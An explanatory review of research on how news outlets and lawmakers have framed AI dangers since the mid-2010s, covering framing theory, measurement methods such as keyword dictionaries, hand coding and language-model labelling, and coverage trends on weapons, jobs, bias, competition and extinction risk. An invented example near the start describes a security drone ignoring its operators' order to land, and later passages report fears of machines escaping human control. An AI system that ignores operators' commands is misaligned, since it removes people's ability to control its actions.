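# How news media and legislatures have framed the dangers of AI since the mid-2010s

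## What a frame is, and how frames in news and debate are counted

Since the mid-2010s, newspapers and lawmakers have described the danger of artificial intelligence (AI) in several competing ways. Some describe machines that select and attack human targets without supervision. Others worry that software will take people's jobs, or that automated decisions will treat people unfairly. Many politicians, especially in the United States, see the danger as losing a race with China, and some AI researchers warn that the technology could escape human control and end humanity. Communication scholars call each of these descriptions a frame. They have searched news archives, parliamentary records and hearings to find out which frames spread, when they spread, and whether lawmakers' attention and laws changed with them.

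In an invented example, a company shows journalists a security drone that patrols warehouses on its own, recognises faces and chooses whom to follow. During the demonstration, the drone ignores an order to land for almost a minute. Four reporters each write an accurate article about it.

| Frame | Problem | Cause | Moral judgement | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | The drone ignored its operators; a far more capable machine might do so for good | Companies build systems that they cannot reliably control | Nobody may gamble with everyone's life | Limits on developing the most powerful systems |
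| Weapons | The same software could choose whom to shoot | Armies want weapons that react faster than soldiers | A machine should never decide to kill | A treaty that requires human supervision |
| Jobs | Security guards will lose their work | The drone costs less than their wages | Workers should not bear the cost alone | Retraining, or a say for unions |
| Bias | The camera misidentifies dark-skinned people more often | The company trained it mostly on white faces | Discrimination is wrong, whoever or whatever commits it | Audits and a right of appeal |

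The four columns after the first come from the communication scholar Entman (1993), in *Framing*. To frame something, he wrote, is to "select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient", and so to promote a particular view of the problem, its cause, its morality or its remedy. A text need not do all four. Entman's example was American reporting on the Cold War, which treated foreign civil wars as the problem, communist rebels as the cause, "atheistic aggression" as the moral charge and US support for the other side as the remedy. A fifth reporter at the drone show could similarly have written that a Chinese rival already sells a better model. This is competition framing, and its usual remedy is more investment.

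Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, argues that frames can change who appears to have a stake in an issue, or the expertise to decide it. A minister would call the trade unions after reading only the jobs article, but the diplomats after reading only the weapons article. What reporters leave out matters as much. Entman writes that before the 1991 Gulf War, American leaders tacitly agreed not to argue for negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait. News coverage then offered two remedies, war soon or sanctions first with war likely later, and anyone who proposed a third had little hope of influencing policy.

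### Emphasis frames and semantic frames

The drone articles contain emphasis frames, because each reporter stressed different facts about the same thing. Psychologists also study equivalency frames, where the facts stay the same and only the wording changes. Entman describes an experiment in which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When the researchers described one programme as saving 200 people for certain, 72% preferred it to a gamble with a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. When they wrote instead that 400 people would die under that programme, only 22% chose it.

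Some scholars would reserve the word "framing" for cases like this. Kunjar, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Computational frame analysis revisited*, disagree because strictly equivalent wordings cover too little of what journalists do. But their broader definition makes it harder to tell why readers' views differ. If people who read the extinction article want stricter laws than people who read the jobs article, the emphasis may have changed their minds, or they may have learned a fact that the others never saw.

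Changing the subject does not by itself create a frame. In *Media Framing*, a review of 152 papers on computational and quantitative frame analysis, Otmakhova, Khanehzar and Frermann (2024) insist that framing needs rival interpretations. Articles on Japanese and Italian food cover different subjects, so they are not competing frames. A report on a hate group's rally, however, can emphasize free speech or the risk of violence, and the choice determines what sort of event the rally appears to be.

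Linguists use the word "frame" more narrowly. A semantic frame is the set of roles that a word brings with it. "Imprison", in Otmakhova and colleagues' example, implies a prisoner, an authority, a prison and perhaps an offence. Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, used software to label frames of this sort in about 49,000 sentences from news sites. In one of their examples, "Why are artists warning against using AI-generated images?", the software finds a "Warning" frame, with artists as the speaker and the use of such images as the topic. Counting these frames shows how often people warn about AI, but not whether they fear autonomous weapons or lost commissions, so two annotators also sorted samples of the sentences by theme. Most other scholars of news and politics use "frame" to mean an emphasis frame.

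### What to think about, and what to think

Agenda-setting is the process by which some issues get the attention of the public, the press or lawmakers while others do not. The political scientist Bernard Cohen gave the idea its best-known form in 1963, when he argued that the press often has little power over what people think but a great deal over which subjects they think about.

In *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media*, the journalism professors McCombs and Shaw tested whether voters' priorities matched the issues prominent in the news during the 1968 US presidential campaign. They interviewed 100 voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, who had not firmly decided how to vote, and asked what the government should concentrate on. They then compared the answers with the prominence of each issue in nine newspapers, magazines and news broadcasts that served the town. The correlation was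 0.967, where 1 would be a perfect match.

McCombs and Shaw cautioned that this did not prove the case. Their main tables compare only five issues. The coverage also reflected to a considerable degree what the candidates stressed, so the press may have passed on an agenda that politicians had set.

Agenda-setting concerns how much people hear about AI, and framing concerns what kind of danger or promise they hear about. The two lines of research have since moved closer together. Weaver, McCombs and Shaw (2004) describe how agenda-setting research expanded from the prominence of whole issues to the prominence of their attributes. On that view, extinction, job loss and bias are attributes of one issue, and each can gain or lose prominence separately. Schiff also distinguishes the public agenda from the institutional agenda, which in his study is that of Congress. Newspapers can cover AI heavily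 for months without a committee taking it up.

### Four ways of measuring frames

Every measurement starts with a corpus, a defined collection of texts such as all the articles on AI in a newspaper's archive. The findings describe those texts, and Entman warned that a frame's presence in a text does not guarantee any influence on readers, who interpret the news through ideas they already hold.

The simplest tool is a keyword dictionary. A researcher lists words that signal a frame, and a computer marks every text that contains one of them. The method is inexpensive and easy to repeat, but it ignores how a writer uses the words. Kunjar and colleagues point out that "we are supportive of AI in education" and the same sentence with "not" in it use nearly the same words. The method can therefore count a column that mocks fears of extinction, or a film review, as extinction framing.

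The length of a text also affects the count. Using dictionaries, Schiff found an innovation frame, which stresses AI's economic promise, in 90% of *New York Times* articles on AI from 2017 to 2019, but in only 28% of tweets on AI by members of Congress. Part of that gap probably reflects real differences of interest, but a long article also has far more chances than a tweet to contain a listed word.

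Topic models need no list, because software groups texts whose words tend to occur together and the researcher names each group after reading its most typical words. The groups are often subjects rather than frames. Nguyen and Hekman (2022), in *The news framing of artificial intelligence*, used a closely related clustering technique to sort 3,098 articles into 14 groups, which they call frames. The group they named "A.I. Weapons" has both "contract" and "ban" among its ten leading words, so it could include both articles that welcome a defence deal and articles that call for outlawing the weapons. Two researchers coded 210 of the articles by hand and agreed with the computer's choice of group 90% of the time, which is good evidence that the groups are recognisable but does not show that they are frames in Entman's sense.

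Kunjar and colleagues compared a topic model's output with seven frames they had found by reading American news about the 2022 mpox epidemic. The model's keyword lists overlapped with four of the seven. Otmakhova and colleagues judged that 42% of the papers they reviewed in the field neither drew on any theory of framing nor compared frames between speakers or over time.

Hand coding means that people read the texts. They write a codebook that defines each frame, label the same articles separately and then check how far they agree. Raw agreement flatters them when a frame is rare. Suppose two coders each find extinction framing in 10 of 100 articles. If they had picked at random, they would still agree on about 82 articles, nearly all of them articles that both left unmarked. Cohen's kappa, the usual measure, subtracts this luck:

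κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two coders actually agree on 90 articles, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. That is mediocre, because the coders had only five of their ten chosen articles in common. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and researchers commonly treat a kappa above 0.6 as reasonably reliable. Krippendorff's alpha is another common measure of agreement between coders.

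In the mpox study, two coders began with an average kappa of 0.57 across the seven frames. They discussed their disagreements, labelled again and reached 0.84. So people can learn to see the same frames, but it takes time, and these two labelled only 100 of the 2,224 relevant articles together. Coders may also find the frames they expected to find. Two people who have talked until they agree may miss the same things, and kappa would not show it.

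The newest method gives the codebook to a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, and compares its labels with people's. Of the models Kunjar and colleagues tested, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 did best, scoring 0.63 against the human labels. This was slightly higher than the human coders scored on their first attempt but well below their second. Two smaller models with freely downloadable weights scored between 0.46 and 0.52 and marked many frames that were not there. All the models had trouble where the human coders had at first. Stronger models have come out since, so these scores will become outdated.

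The more lasting problem is that small labelling errors can lead to wrong conclusions. In *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), Baumann, Röttger and colleagues used 18 language models to repeat 37 labelling tasks from 21 social-science datasets, then used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. One such hypothesis might be that Conservative manifestos in Britain take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. The conclusions were wrong, judged against the original reference labels, about 31% of the time for the best models and half the time for small ones. Classifying frames was among the riskiest tasks, with error rates above 65% in some set-ups. The models mostly missed real differences, but they also found some that didn't exist.

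Better prompts hardly helped. The strongest warning sign was a result close to the threshold of statistical significance. Human labels gave the best protection against false differences. With only 100 human labels and no machine labels, the rate of false findings was around 10%, compared with 30–40% when Baumann and colleagues mixed human and machine labels without correction. A small difference between two newspapers therefore deserves little trust if a language model supplied the labels and nobody checked them against a human sample.

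### Count and share

Researchers can report the labels as a count or a share. The count is the number of articles or speeches that use a frame, and the share is that number divided by all articles or speeches about AI. Suppose a newspaper publishes 100 articles on AI in one year, and 20 of them warn of extinction. The next year it publishes 400, and 40 of them do. The count has doubled, but the share has fallen from 20% to 10%.

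A campaigner could truthfully say that extinction warnings had doubled, and a critic could reply that their share of AI coverage had halved. The count is the better guide to how often a regular reader came across the warning, and the share to how common it was relative to everything else reporters wrote about AI.

Shares also depend on which texts a researcher includes. Nguyen and Hekman kept an article only if it used a term for AI at least twice in the text or once in the title or summary. Schiff took every *New York Times* article that contained the phrase "artificial intelligence". A looser rule admits articles that mention AI in passing, which enlarge the total without adding many warnings. Ryazanov and colleagues counted sentences, so their shares are not directly comparable with shares of articles. Shares can also add up to more than 100%, because one text can carry several frames.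 Schiff's 5,773 newspaper articles received 13,048 labels for three frames. A figure of 10% in one study and 20% in another may reflect only different rules.

### Dates

Much of the argument over AI's dangers has gathered around eight events:

- 28 July 2015: AI and robotics researchers publish an open letter against autonomous weapons.
- July 2017: China's government publishes a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030.
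- 30 November 2022: the American company OpenAI launches the chatbot ChatGPT.
- 22 March 2023: the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, publishes an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems.
- 30 May 2023: the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, publishes a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction.
- 1 November 2023: the British government opens the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park.
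- 1 August 2024: the European Union's AI Act enters into force.
- Autumn 2026: a new round of public warnings about extinction begins.

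## News coverage before ChatGPT: killer robots, job loss, bias and competition

The largest count of AI frames from the years before ChatGPT covers American news from 2012 to 2020. For *Contending Frames* (2021), Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, searched 7.9 million articles from 325 national, trade and newswire sources in the LexisNexis database. They found 125,567 articles that mentioned AI and looked in them for four frames. Competition presents AI as a race between countries or companies. Killer Robots presents it as a weapon, World Without Work presents it as replacing workers instead of helping them, and Economic Gold Rush presents it as a source of enormous wealth.

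They identified the frames with keyword dictionaries. An article counted as Competition if "AI" or "artificial intelligence" appeared within 20 characters, or about three words, of a term such as "arms race", "Sputnik", "battle" or "rivalry". For the other frames, most of the listed terms could appear anywhere in an article that mentioned AI. The terms for World Without Work included "mass joblessness" and "winners and losers", and those for Economic Gold Rush included "golden opportunity".

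Only 3,207 articles, or 2.6%, matched any of the lists. Competition appeared in 1,702 articles, World Without Work in 688, Economic Gold Rush in 670 and Killer Robots in 480. Articles with two frames are counted twice. As a share of AI coverage, Competition, Killer Robots and World Without Work all peaked in 2015. Killer Robots was almost as common as Competition that year, and Imbrie and colleagues point to lobbying by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants to ban such weapons. Economic Gold Rush peaked in 2018. The researchers conclude that threats dominated the early debate and that attention to opportunities came later.

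| Frame | Peak year by share | Articles, 2012–2019 | Share, 2012–2019 | Articles, 2020 | Share, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 2015 | 974 | 1.4% | 728 | 1.3% |
| World Without Work | 2015 | 387 | 0.6% | 301 | 0.5% |
| Economic Gold Rush | 2018 | 333 | 0.5% | 337 | 0.6% |
| Killer Robots | 2015 | 384 | 0.6% | 96 | 0.2% |

The peak years and the 2020 figures come directly from Imbrie and colleagues. The 2012–2019 figures can be calculated by subtracting the 2020 data from their nine-year totals, using the number of AI articles that appeared in 2020.

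### How a frame can shrink while its articles multiply

That number is easy to work out. If 728 Competition articles made up 1.3% of the AI articles of 2020, the total was:

728 / 0.013 = 56,000

Because 1.3% is rounded, the true total could be anywhere from about 54,000 to 58,000. Either way, about 45% of all the AI articles in the nine years appeared in the last one. The eight earlier years had about 70,000 in total, an average of fewer than 9,000 a year.

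Killer Robots articles averaged 48 a year from 2012 to 2019, and there were 96 in 2020, though some earlier year may have had more. Their share of all AI articles fell to about a third of its earlier level because the total number of AI articles had grown more than sixfold. American outlets were still publishing nearly two articles a week about autonomous weapons in 2020, so the smaller share doesn't show that journalists had lost interest in them.

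The jump in 2020 is suspicious because newspaper coverage shows no similar rise. Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, counted articles with AI as a main subject in *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal*. The number rose from about 2016, peaked in 2019 and then declined until ChatGPT. Nguyen and Hekman found a peak in 2018 in *The New York Times*, *The Guardian*, *Wired* and *Gizmodo*.

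Most of the extra articles in CSET's corpus must therefore have come from elsewhere, most likely from press releases. Three press-release services, PR Newswire, PRWeb and Business Wire, supplied 43% of the AI articles over the whole period, while *The New York Times* supplied 3%. Every announcement of an "AI-powered" product added to the total number of AI articles, so the share of Killer Robots articles may have fallen mainly because companies advertised more. Some outlets also entered the LexisNexis database only in 2020. Imbrie and colleagues did not correct for that, but they report that their main conclusions hold regardless.

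### Press releases, missed articles and the meaning of "competition"

Press releases were also spread very unevenly across the frames. The three press-release services account for 45% of the Economic Gold Rush articles, 30% of the Competition articles, 11% of World Without Work and under 8% of Killer Robots. Without them, Competition still leads comfortably with 1,193 articles, while Economic Gold Rush drops to last place with 369. *The New York Times* used the gold-rush frame in only seven articles in nine years. Much of the turn from threat to opportunity after 2015 therefore came from companies describing their own prospects, not from journalists changing their minds.

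Competition does lead the other frames, but it covers rivalry between businesses as well as the race between the United States and China. Its articles mention Google more often than any other organisation, and its word list could also match a press release about a start-up's "strategic advantage" or a student AI competition. Imbrie and colleagues suggest that foreign-policy specialists hardened their language between 2012 and 2015 and that general outlets then picked it up. Their earlier study of three outlets found that the frame lost share after 2015, while their wider corpus shows it levelling off. The levelling off fits their explanation, but it fits equally well with growth in corporate and financial news, in which companies "battle" for customers.

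Other outlets covered the dangers in different proportions. *The New York Times* published 121 Killer Robots articles, 105 Competition articles and 79 World Without Work articles. CNN published 119 on Competition, 58 on World Without Work and 55 on Killer Robots. Seeking Alpha, a website for investors, published 107 on World Without Work and two on Killer Robots. In Nguyen and Hekman's four outlets, which include no press releases, the three topics received similar amounts of coverage. Their software grouped 112 articles under China and international competition, 110 under weapons and 93 under the automation of labour, each between 3% and 4% of the total. Coverage of the rivalry between the United States and China became visible in those outlets around 2016.

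The dictionaries probably missed about as many framed articles as they found. Imbrie and colleagues read a random 250 articles and found that "only six" should have matched a frame but had not. At that rate, 2.4%, the dictionaries would have missed about 2,900 of the roughly 122,000 articles without a frame, nearly as many as the 3,207 in the whole analysis. The sample was small, so the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 1,000 to 6,000. The order of the frames may well still hold, since nothing suggests that the dictionaries missed one frame far more than another, but small differences between years deserve little weight.

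The same sample of 250 articles explains why more than 95% of AI articles in the study used none of the four frames. Most of the sample consisted of advertisements, passing mentions of AI as a product feature, or articles that used some other frame. Imbrie and colleagues infer that policymakers "may have leeway to shape the public discourse". The evidence for that is thin, because an announcement of new accounting software, for example, has no bearing on how open the debate is.

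### Killer robots or human extinction?

The list for Killer Robots includes "autonomous weapons", "slaughterbots" and "laws of war", but also "existential risk", "threat to humanity" and "human control". An article about a superintelligent machine that escapes its makers could therefore count as a Killer Robots article even if it never mentioned a weapon. So could an article in which "ban" appeared near "AI", whatever the ban was on. Elon Musk, who told an audience in 2014 that AI was our "biggest existential threat", is the person these articles mention most often, and the US Department of Defense is the government body they mention most often. The category evidently includes articles about weapons and articles about existential risk, but the published totals don't count them separately.

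To some extent, news coverage mixed fears of killer robots with fears of existential risk. Imbrie and colleagues illustrate the killer-robot frame with a CNN report on General Paul Selva, then the second-highest-ranking US military officer, who warned against unleashing on humanity "a set of robots that we don't know how to control". Scholars have mixed the two as well. *Robots vs algorithms* (Crépel et al., 2022) treats a 2015 open letter signed by Musk, Stephen Hawking, Steve Wozniak and Noam Chomsky as a milestone in warnings of existential risk. The best-known letter that all four signed that year was the July appeal against autonomous weapons.

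*Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), by the computer scientists Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz, measured different fears about AI separately in *New York Times* coverage. Fast and Horvitz collected more than three million articles published from January 1986 to May 2016 and extracted over 8,000 paragraphs that contained "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". Three workers hired through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, rated each paragraph's outlook from pessimistic to optimistic and marked any hopes and concerns it expressed. Military applications, loss of control and a harmful "singularity", in which machines replace or kill humans, were separate categories.

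The share of AI articles that expressed fear of losing control had more than tripled since the 1980s. In 2009 *The New York Times* reported that computer scientists were debating whether to limit research that might lead to a loss of human control, after a meeting at Asilomar in California that Horvitz had helped to lead. By 2015 the newspaper was explaining why Musk and Hawking were worried. "Doomsday" is among the most distinctive keywords the newspaper gave its AI articles from 2010 to 2015, along with "driverless vehicles" and "start-ups".

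The tripling started from a low base. Workers found only 231 mentions of losing control of AI in thirty years, and Fast and Horvitz counted a mention if one of the three workers flagged it. When they tested that rule on paragraphs about military applications, about a fifth of the paragraphs that one worker had flagged did not express the concern. Requiring two votes removed all of these errors but also threw out 41% of the correct labels. The lenient rule probably inflated the numbers without creating the trend, since the workers labelled old and new paragraphs under the same instructions. The small number of AI articles in the 1980s and 1990s is a bigger worry, because a handful of them could change a yearly percentage substantially.

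Fast and Horvitz also trained software on the workers' labels and ran it on Reddit posts about AI from 2010 to 2015, where fear of losing control of AI also rose. They offer this as some evidence that the newspaper reflected wider attitudes. The rise may equally mean that Reddit users were discussing the same news.

Their data stop in mid-2016, so they cannot show whether the fear later faded, as CSET's Killer Robots share did. *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers* (Chuan, Tsai and Cho, 2019) suggests that it had not faded by 2018. Three graduate students hand-coded a sample of 399 articles published between January 2009 and September 2018 in *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post*, *USA Today*, the *Los Angeles Times* and the *New York Post*. The topic labelled "Threat" was more common in 2018 than in any earlier year, and it was the main topic of 34 of the 399 articles.

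The students also scored how specifically each article discussed a risk. Articles were comparatively vague about threats to human existence and runaway technology. They were more specific about privacy, lost jobs and misuse than about those threats or any of AI's benefits. Perhaps this is to be expected, since reporters can interview workers who have lost their jobs, while human extinction remains hypothetical.

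### Job loss loses ground

The jobs framing was older than the fear of losing control, and the studies suggest that it had weakened in leading newspapers by the time ChatGPT was released. Fast and Horvitz found that the first *New York Times* article expressing worry about AI and employment appeared in the early 1980s. That worry grew sharply in the years before 2016, while the hope that AI would make work easier, or free people from it, became less common. The share of CSET's World Without Work frame peaked in 2015. Over the decade to 2018, though, Chuan and colleagues found that job loss was one of the three most common risks, along with the technology's shortcomings and threats to privacy.

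By 2021, fears of massive job losses had almost disappeared from the best-known papers. Vicsek and colleagues examined all 208 articles with AI as their central topic that *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal* published from July 2021 to June 2022. Only five mentioned such fears. Some articles presented AI's slow progress as good news for workers, since the tools could help programmers or teachers without replacing them.

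Part of the difference comes from the definitions. Chuan and colleagues counted any mention of lost jobs, while Vicsek and colleagues counted only mass unemployment. CSET's list also included the phrase "fourth industrial revolution", which someone promising growth could just as easily use, and CSET found 301 articles in 2020, far more than in an average earlier year. The findings suggest that by 2021 editors at three leading newspapers no longer treated mass unemployment as a main story about AI, but they don't show that the fear had vanished from the press.

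### Bias becomes a regular theme

CSET did not count coverage of bias. Imbrie and colleagues mention it at the end, under the name "Wolf in Sheep's Clothing", as one of several "proto-frames" for others to study. Fast and Horvitz had no category for it either. Their ethics category covered machines that lack moral reasoning, and they thought worries about humanity's survival partly explained that category's growth. Yet their introduction, written in 2016, cites an investigation that year by the American news organisation ProPublica into biased software in criminal sentencing.

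The theme began to appear regularly over the next two years. In Chuan and colleagues' sample, ethics came up in 8.1% of the articles from 2017 (about 10) and 26.8% of those from 2018 (about 38). With so few articles the exact percentages are shaky, but the direction is fairly clear. Their ethics topic covers more than bias, though, and most of these articles raised general questions about privacy or misuse in a headline or closing paragraph without exploring them.

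Ouchchy, Coin and Dubljević (2020), three researchers at North Carolina State University, counted only articles about the ethics of AI. For *AI in the headlines*, they searched a database of newspapers, magazines and blogs for terms such as "artificial intelligence" within two words of "ethics" or "moral". After removing duplicates and irrelevant texts, they had 254 articles. None dated from 2013, the first year of the search, and 129 came from 2018, although they ran the search that October.

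| Issue in articles on AI ethics | Articles |
|---|---|
| Prejudice | 57 |
| Privacy and data protection | 55 |
| Transparency | 45 |
| Job loss and economic impact | 39 |
| AI decision-making | 35 |
| Responsibility and liability | 32 |
| Weaponisation | 29 |

Prejudice was the most common concern, appearing about twice as often as weapons. One typical article listed soap dispensers that ignore dark skin and cameras that mistake East Asian eyes for blinking. The search favoured such articles because people tend to use the word "ethics" for bias and privacy, whereas an article on unemployment may never use it. The table therefore shows how common each concern was within the debate on ethics, but not in AI news as a whole. Ouchchy and colleagues also point out that writers seldom proposed a remedy. They found 57 articles on prejudice but only three recommendations about controlling it. In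 Entman's terms, most of these journalists defined a problem without suggesting a remedy.

The best evidence on AI news as a whole is Nguyen and Hekman's corpus, which runs from January 2010 to May 2021. They searched every article for words associated with four risks. Words for data bias, such as "discrimination", "racism" and "sexism", appeared in 931 articles, or 30%. Surveillance came up in 24%, cybercrime and cyberwar in 20%, and disinformation in 9%. Mentions of all four risks increased as newspapers began to cover AI in more areas of life. Nguyen and Hekman date this broadening to 2013 and 2014, and it peaked around 2017.

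The risks mentioned varied by subject. Among articles on governance, 69% mentioned bias and 60% surveillance. Among those on China and international politics, surveillance and cyberwar were the most common risks, at 55% each. Only 11% of articles on the technology itself mentioned bias. The number of governance articles grew from two in 2012 to 84 in 2019. Bias became a regular theme at about the time that journalists began to treat AI as something to regulate, often in the same articles. Nguyen and Hekman think that debates about government intervention are often a reaction to perceived risks. This is plausible, but the fact that articles mention both does not show which led to the other.

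The 55% rate of bias words in articles about AI weapons, twice the rate for cyberwar, looks too high. Some of those articles may well discuss racial bias in targeting. But in the ethics of war, "discrimination" also means telling soldiers from civilians, so an article that doubts whether a robot could do this would match the dictionary of bias words. The overall figure of 30% is probably a little inflated too.

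In 2021 and 2022, bias, marginalisation or inequality came up in a quarter of the articles that Vicsek and colleagues read by hand, so the theme had lasted even though overall coverage had fallen since 2019. Surveillance or privacy came up in a fifth of the articles and disinformation in about a tenth.

Critics of biased software and critics of runaway machines seem to have been having largely separate debates. *AI critiques in the press* used software to map the language of press articles and found two distinct vocabularies. Articles about "algorithms" criticised bias, discrimination, surveillance and censorship, with particular groups of people as the victims. Articles about "AI" and "robots" expressed fear of machines acting on their own. Any count in this section that begins with a search for "artificial intelligence" would miss a report on an unfair "algorithm" that never used that phrase,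 so these studies probably understate how often newspapers covered bias.

### Hopeful or fearful?

Researchers disagree about the overall tone of this coverage, and some interpret the same studies differently. Fast and Horvitz found two to three times as many optimistic as pessimistic articles throughout the thirty years they studied. *Landscape of Generative AI in Global News* (2024) cites them as evidence of consistent optimism, together with a 2020 study by Colin Garvey and Chandler Maskal that found mostly positive AI news from 1956 to 2018. The review *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) cites the same two studies as evidence that optimistic reporting gave way to criticism. Fast and Horvitz's data support the first reading for overall tone. The data give the second reading some support, but only for particular concerns, such as losing control of AI, which can appear in articles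 that are optimistic overall.

| Study | Texts | Hopeful | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast and Horvitz | *New York Times*, 1986–2016 | Two to three times as many optimistic articles as pessimistic ones | |
| Chuan and colleagues | 399 articles, five US newspapers, 2009–2018 | 53% mention a benefit | 48% mention a risk |
| Ouchchy and colleagues | 254 articles on AI ethics, 2014–2018 | 10% enthusiastic | 22% critical |
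| Vicsek and colleagues | 208 articles, three US newspapers, 2021–2022 | 46% mainly benefits | 37% mainly costs |

These numbers measure different things. Chuan and colleagues asked whether an article mentioned any benefit or risk, so one article could do both. Ouchchy and colleagues judged tone, and put 68% of their articles in a "balanced/neutral" category that also included articles with no particular tone. Even on job loss, where they had expected alarm, they judged 33 of 39 articles balanced. They take this as a sign that the press avoided hype, but one would expect a similar result from such a broad category.

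Whether coverage appears to stress AI's benefits or its costs can depend on which newspapers are sampled. Nearly half of the articles in Vicsek and colleagues' sample come from *The Wall Street Journal*, where 58% stressed benefits and 27% costs. In the other two papers combined, 46% were mainly about costs and 34% mainly about benefits. *The Washington Post* was the most critical of the three. Nguyen and Hekman similarly found a slightly more negative tone in *The New York Times* and *The Guardian* than in the technology magazines *Wired* and *Gizmodo*, although the gap was small compared with the variation within each outlet. They note that both newspapers lean left, and that centre-right papers might frame AI differently.

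The kind of AI matters just as much. *Population health AI researchers' perceptions of the public portrayal of AI* found that 78 of 90 newspaper articles about health care were hopeful and four were negative. *Reporting of screening and diagnostic AI* also found far more positive coverage than for AI in general. Chuan and colleagues found that 51 articles mainly about business discussed only benefits and 15 only risks. Among articles mainly about ethics, three discussed only benefits and 12 only risks. A corpus with many business articles will therefore look hopeful even if no reporter's opinion changes.

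This makes it hard to say whether the press as a whole became more critical, but *The New York Times* appears in nearly every study. Ryazanov and colleagues complain that it dominates the most comprehensive research, which seriously weakens claims about "the media" but makes it easier to trace how one paper changed over time. Up to 2016, its optimistic articles on AI outnumbered pessimistic ones by at least two to one. In 2021 and 2022, 43% of its articles were mainly about costs and 38% mainly about benefits. The two research teams used different methods, and Vicsek and colleagues had only 60 articles from the paper. But the shift is large, and it agrees with Nguyen and Hekman's finding that tone became more critical between 2010 and 2021. Most likely, *The New York Times* was hopeful about AI until some time after 2016 and criticism then caught up with optimism, while business and health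 coverage stayed positive.

Whom journalists quoted made an even bigger difference. Vicsek and colleagues checked whether the people cited in each article had a stake in the AI product under discussion, counting both company staff and university researchers who were building it. Of the articles that cited only people with a stake, 71% stressed benefits, compared with 12% of those that cited only others or nobody. Only eight articles in the year cited an activist, and seven of those were mainly about costs. Some of the gap in stressing benefits must come from the choice of story, since a reporter writing about a product launch will call the company and one writing about a scandal will call its critics. Reporters at some newspapers also pushed back more readily than those at others. Among articles that cited only people with a stake, 38% in *The New York Times* still stressed costs, compared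 with 7% in *The Wall Street Journal*.

Business sources were common in earlier years too. Chuan and colleagues found company sources in 65% of the articles they studied and scientists in 29%. Politicians were seldom quoted, though more often from 2015. In Vicsek and colleagues' sample, articles that cited a politician or official were mostly critical, with 63% mainly about AI's drawbacks.

The most common complaint in the last year before ChatGPT was that AI did not work very well. More than half of the 208 articles described its limitations, and more articles expressed disappointment than made grand predictions. One presented IBM's Watson, the computer that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, as a lesson in hype. Nine in ten articles dealt mainly with the present. A *Washington Post* columnist wondered in June 2022 whether humans had "spawned something we cannot govern", but only a few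 articles all year mentioned a threat to humanity's existence. The word "superintelligence" hardly appeared, and the writers who used it were usually complaining about exaggeration.

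## News coverage since ChatGPT and the rise of extinction warnings

Leading American newspapers hardly mentioned AI as a threat to humanity's existence in the year before ChatGPT, but British newspapers had mentioned the idea occasionally for fifteen years. For *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*, a University of Nottingham blog post, Nerlich (2023) searched the news database Nexis on 8 June 2023 for articles containing "existential risk" together with "AI" or "artificial intelligence". She found more than 2,000 in English since 2005. A search of British newspapers alone found about 200, the oldest from 2007, or roughly one a month across all of them.

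### "Existential risk" in the British press

The 2007 article, in *The Daily Telegraph*, was about a television series in which the physicist Michio Kaku looked forward to humanity's mastery of nature. AI appeared in it as one marvel among several, alongside the decoding of DNA. One of Kaku's guests was Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher who studied existential risk. British coverage mentioned him repeatedly from then on.

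Nerlich thinks the phrase really reached the media in 2012, when Astronomer Royal Martin Rees, philosopher Huw Price and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn set up the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge. The centre concentrated on four threats to humanity: AI, climate change, nuclear war and rogue biotechnology. Some tabloids called it the centre for Terminator studies, after the films about murderous machines. Journalists still quoted its founders, and Rees and the centre dominated the coverage for some years.

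After that, the subject tended to return to the news when a famous person, a book or a film drew attention to it. In May 2014, Stephen Hawking and three other scientists used the release of *Transcendence*, a Hollywood film about AI, to argue in *The Independent* that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction could be our worst mistake ever. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out the same year. Elon Musk's name appeared more often from 2015. When he and 115 other specialists called for a ban on autonomous weapons in 2017, *The Guardian*'s report repeated his description of AI as the "biggest existential threat". British reporters were discussing killer robots and extinction together, much as the American articles in CSET's corpus did.

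Interest picked up from about 2017 and surged in 2023, after the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton left Google and warned about the technology he had helped to create. Nerlich gives no yearly totals, so the size of the surge is unknown. Her search also missed articles that wrote of "extinction" or "the end of humanity" without using the words "existential risk". Articles that use the phrase do not necessarily endorse the fear. Rees told *The Sunday Telegraph* in September 2022 that we were "more likely to suffer from human stupidity than artificial intelligence", and in June 2023 he said that AI posed a threat on the scale of a pandemic but would not mean the death of humanity.

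### Six months either side of ChatGPT

Ryazanov and colleagues measured much more exactly what changed at the end of 2022. They collected 5,846 articles that mention AI and appeared between 31 May 2022 and 31 May 2023, half a year on each side of ChatGPT's launch. They wanted to study the news that most people read rather than the newspapers that scholars prefer, so they took a ranking of the world's most visited English-language news sites and dropped those behind a paywall. This excluded *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* and left 18 sites, including the BBC, CNN, Fox News, the *Daily Mail*, *Forbes* and *The Times of India*.

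Average coverage rose from 132 articles a month before the launch to 842 after it. In their abstract, the researchers report a tenfold rise in media attention, but 842 is only 6.4 times 132. Six months at each average adds up to 5,844 articles, almost exactly the size of the corpus, so the sixfold figure is more reliable.

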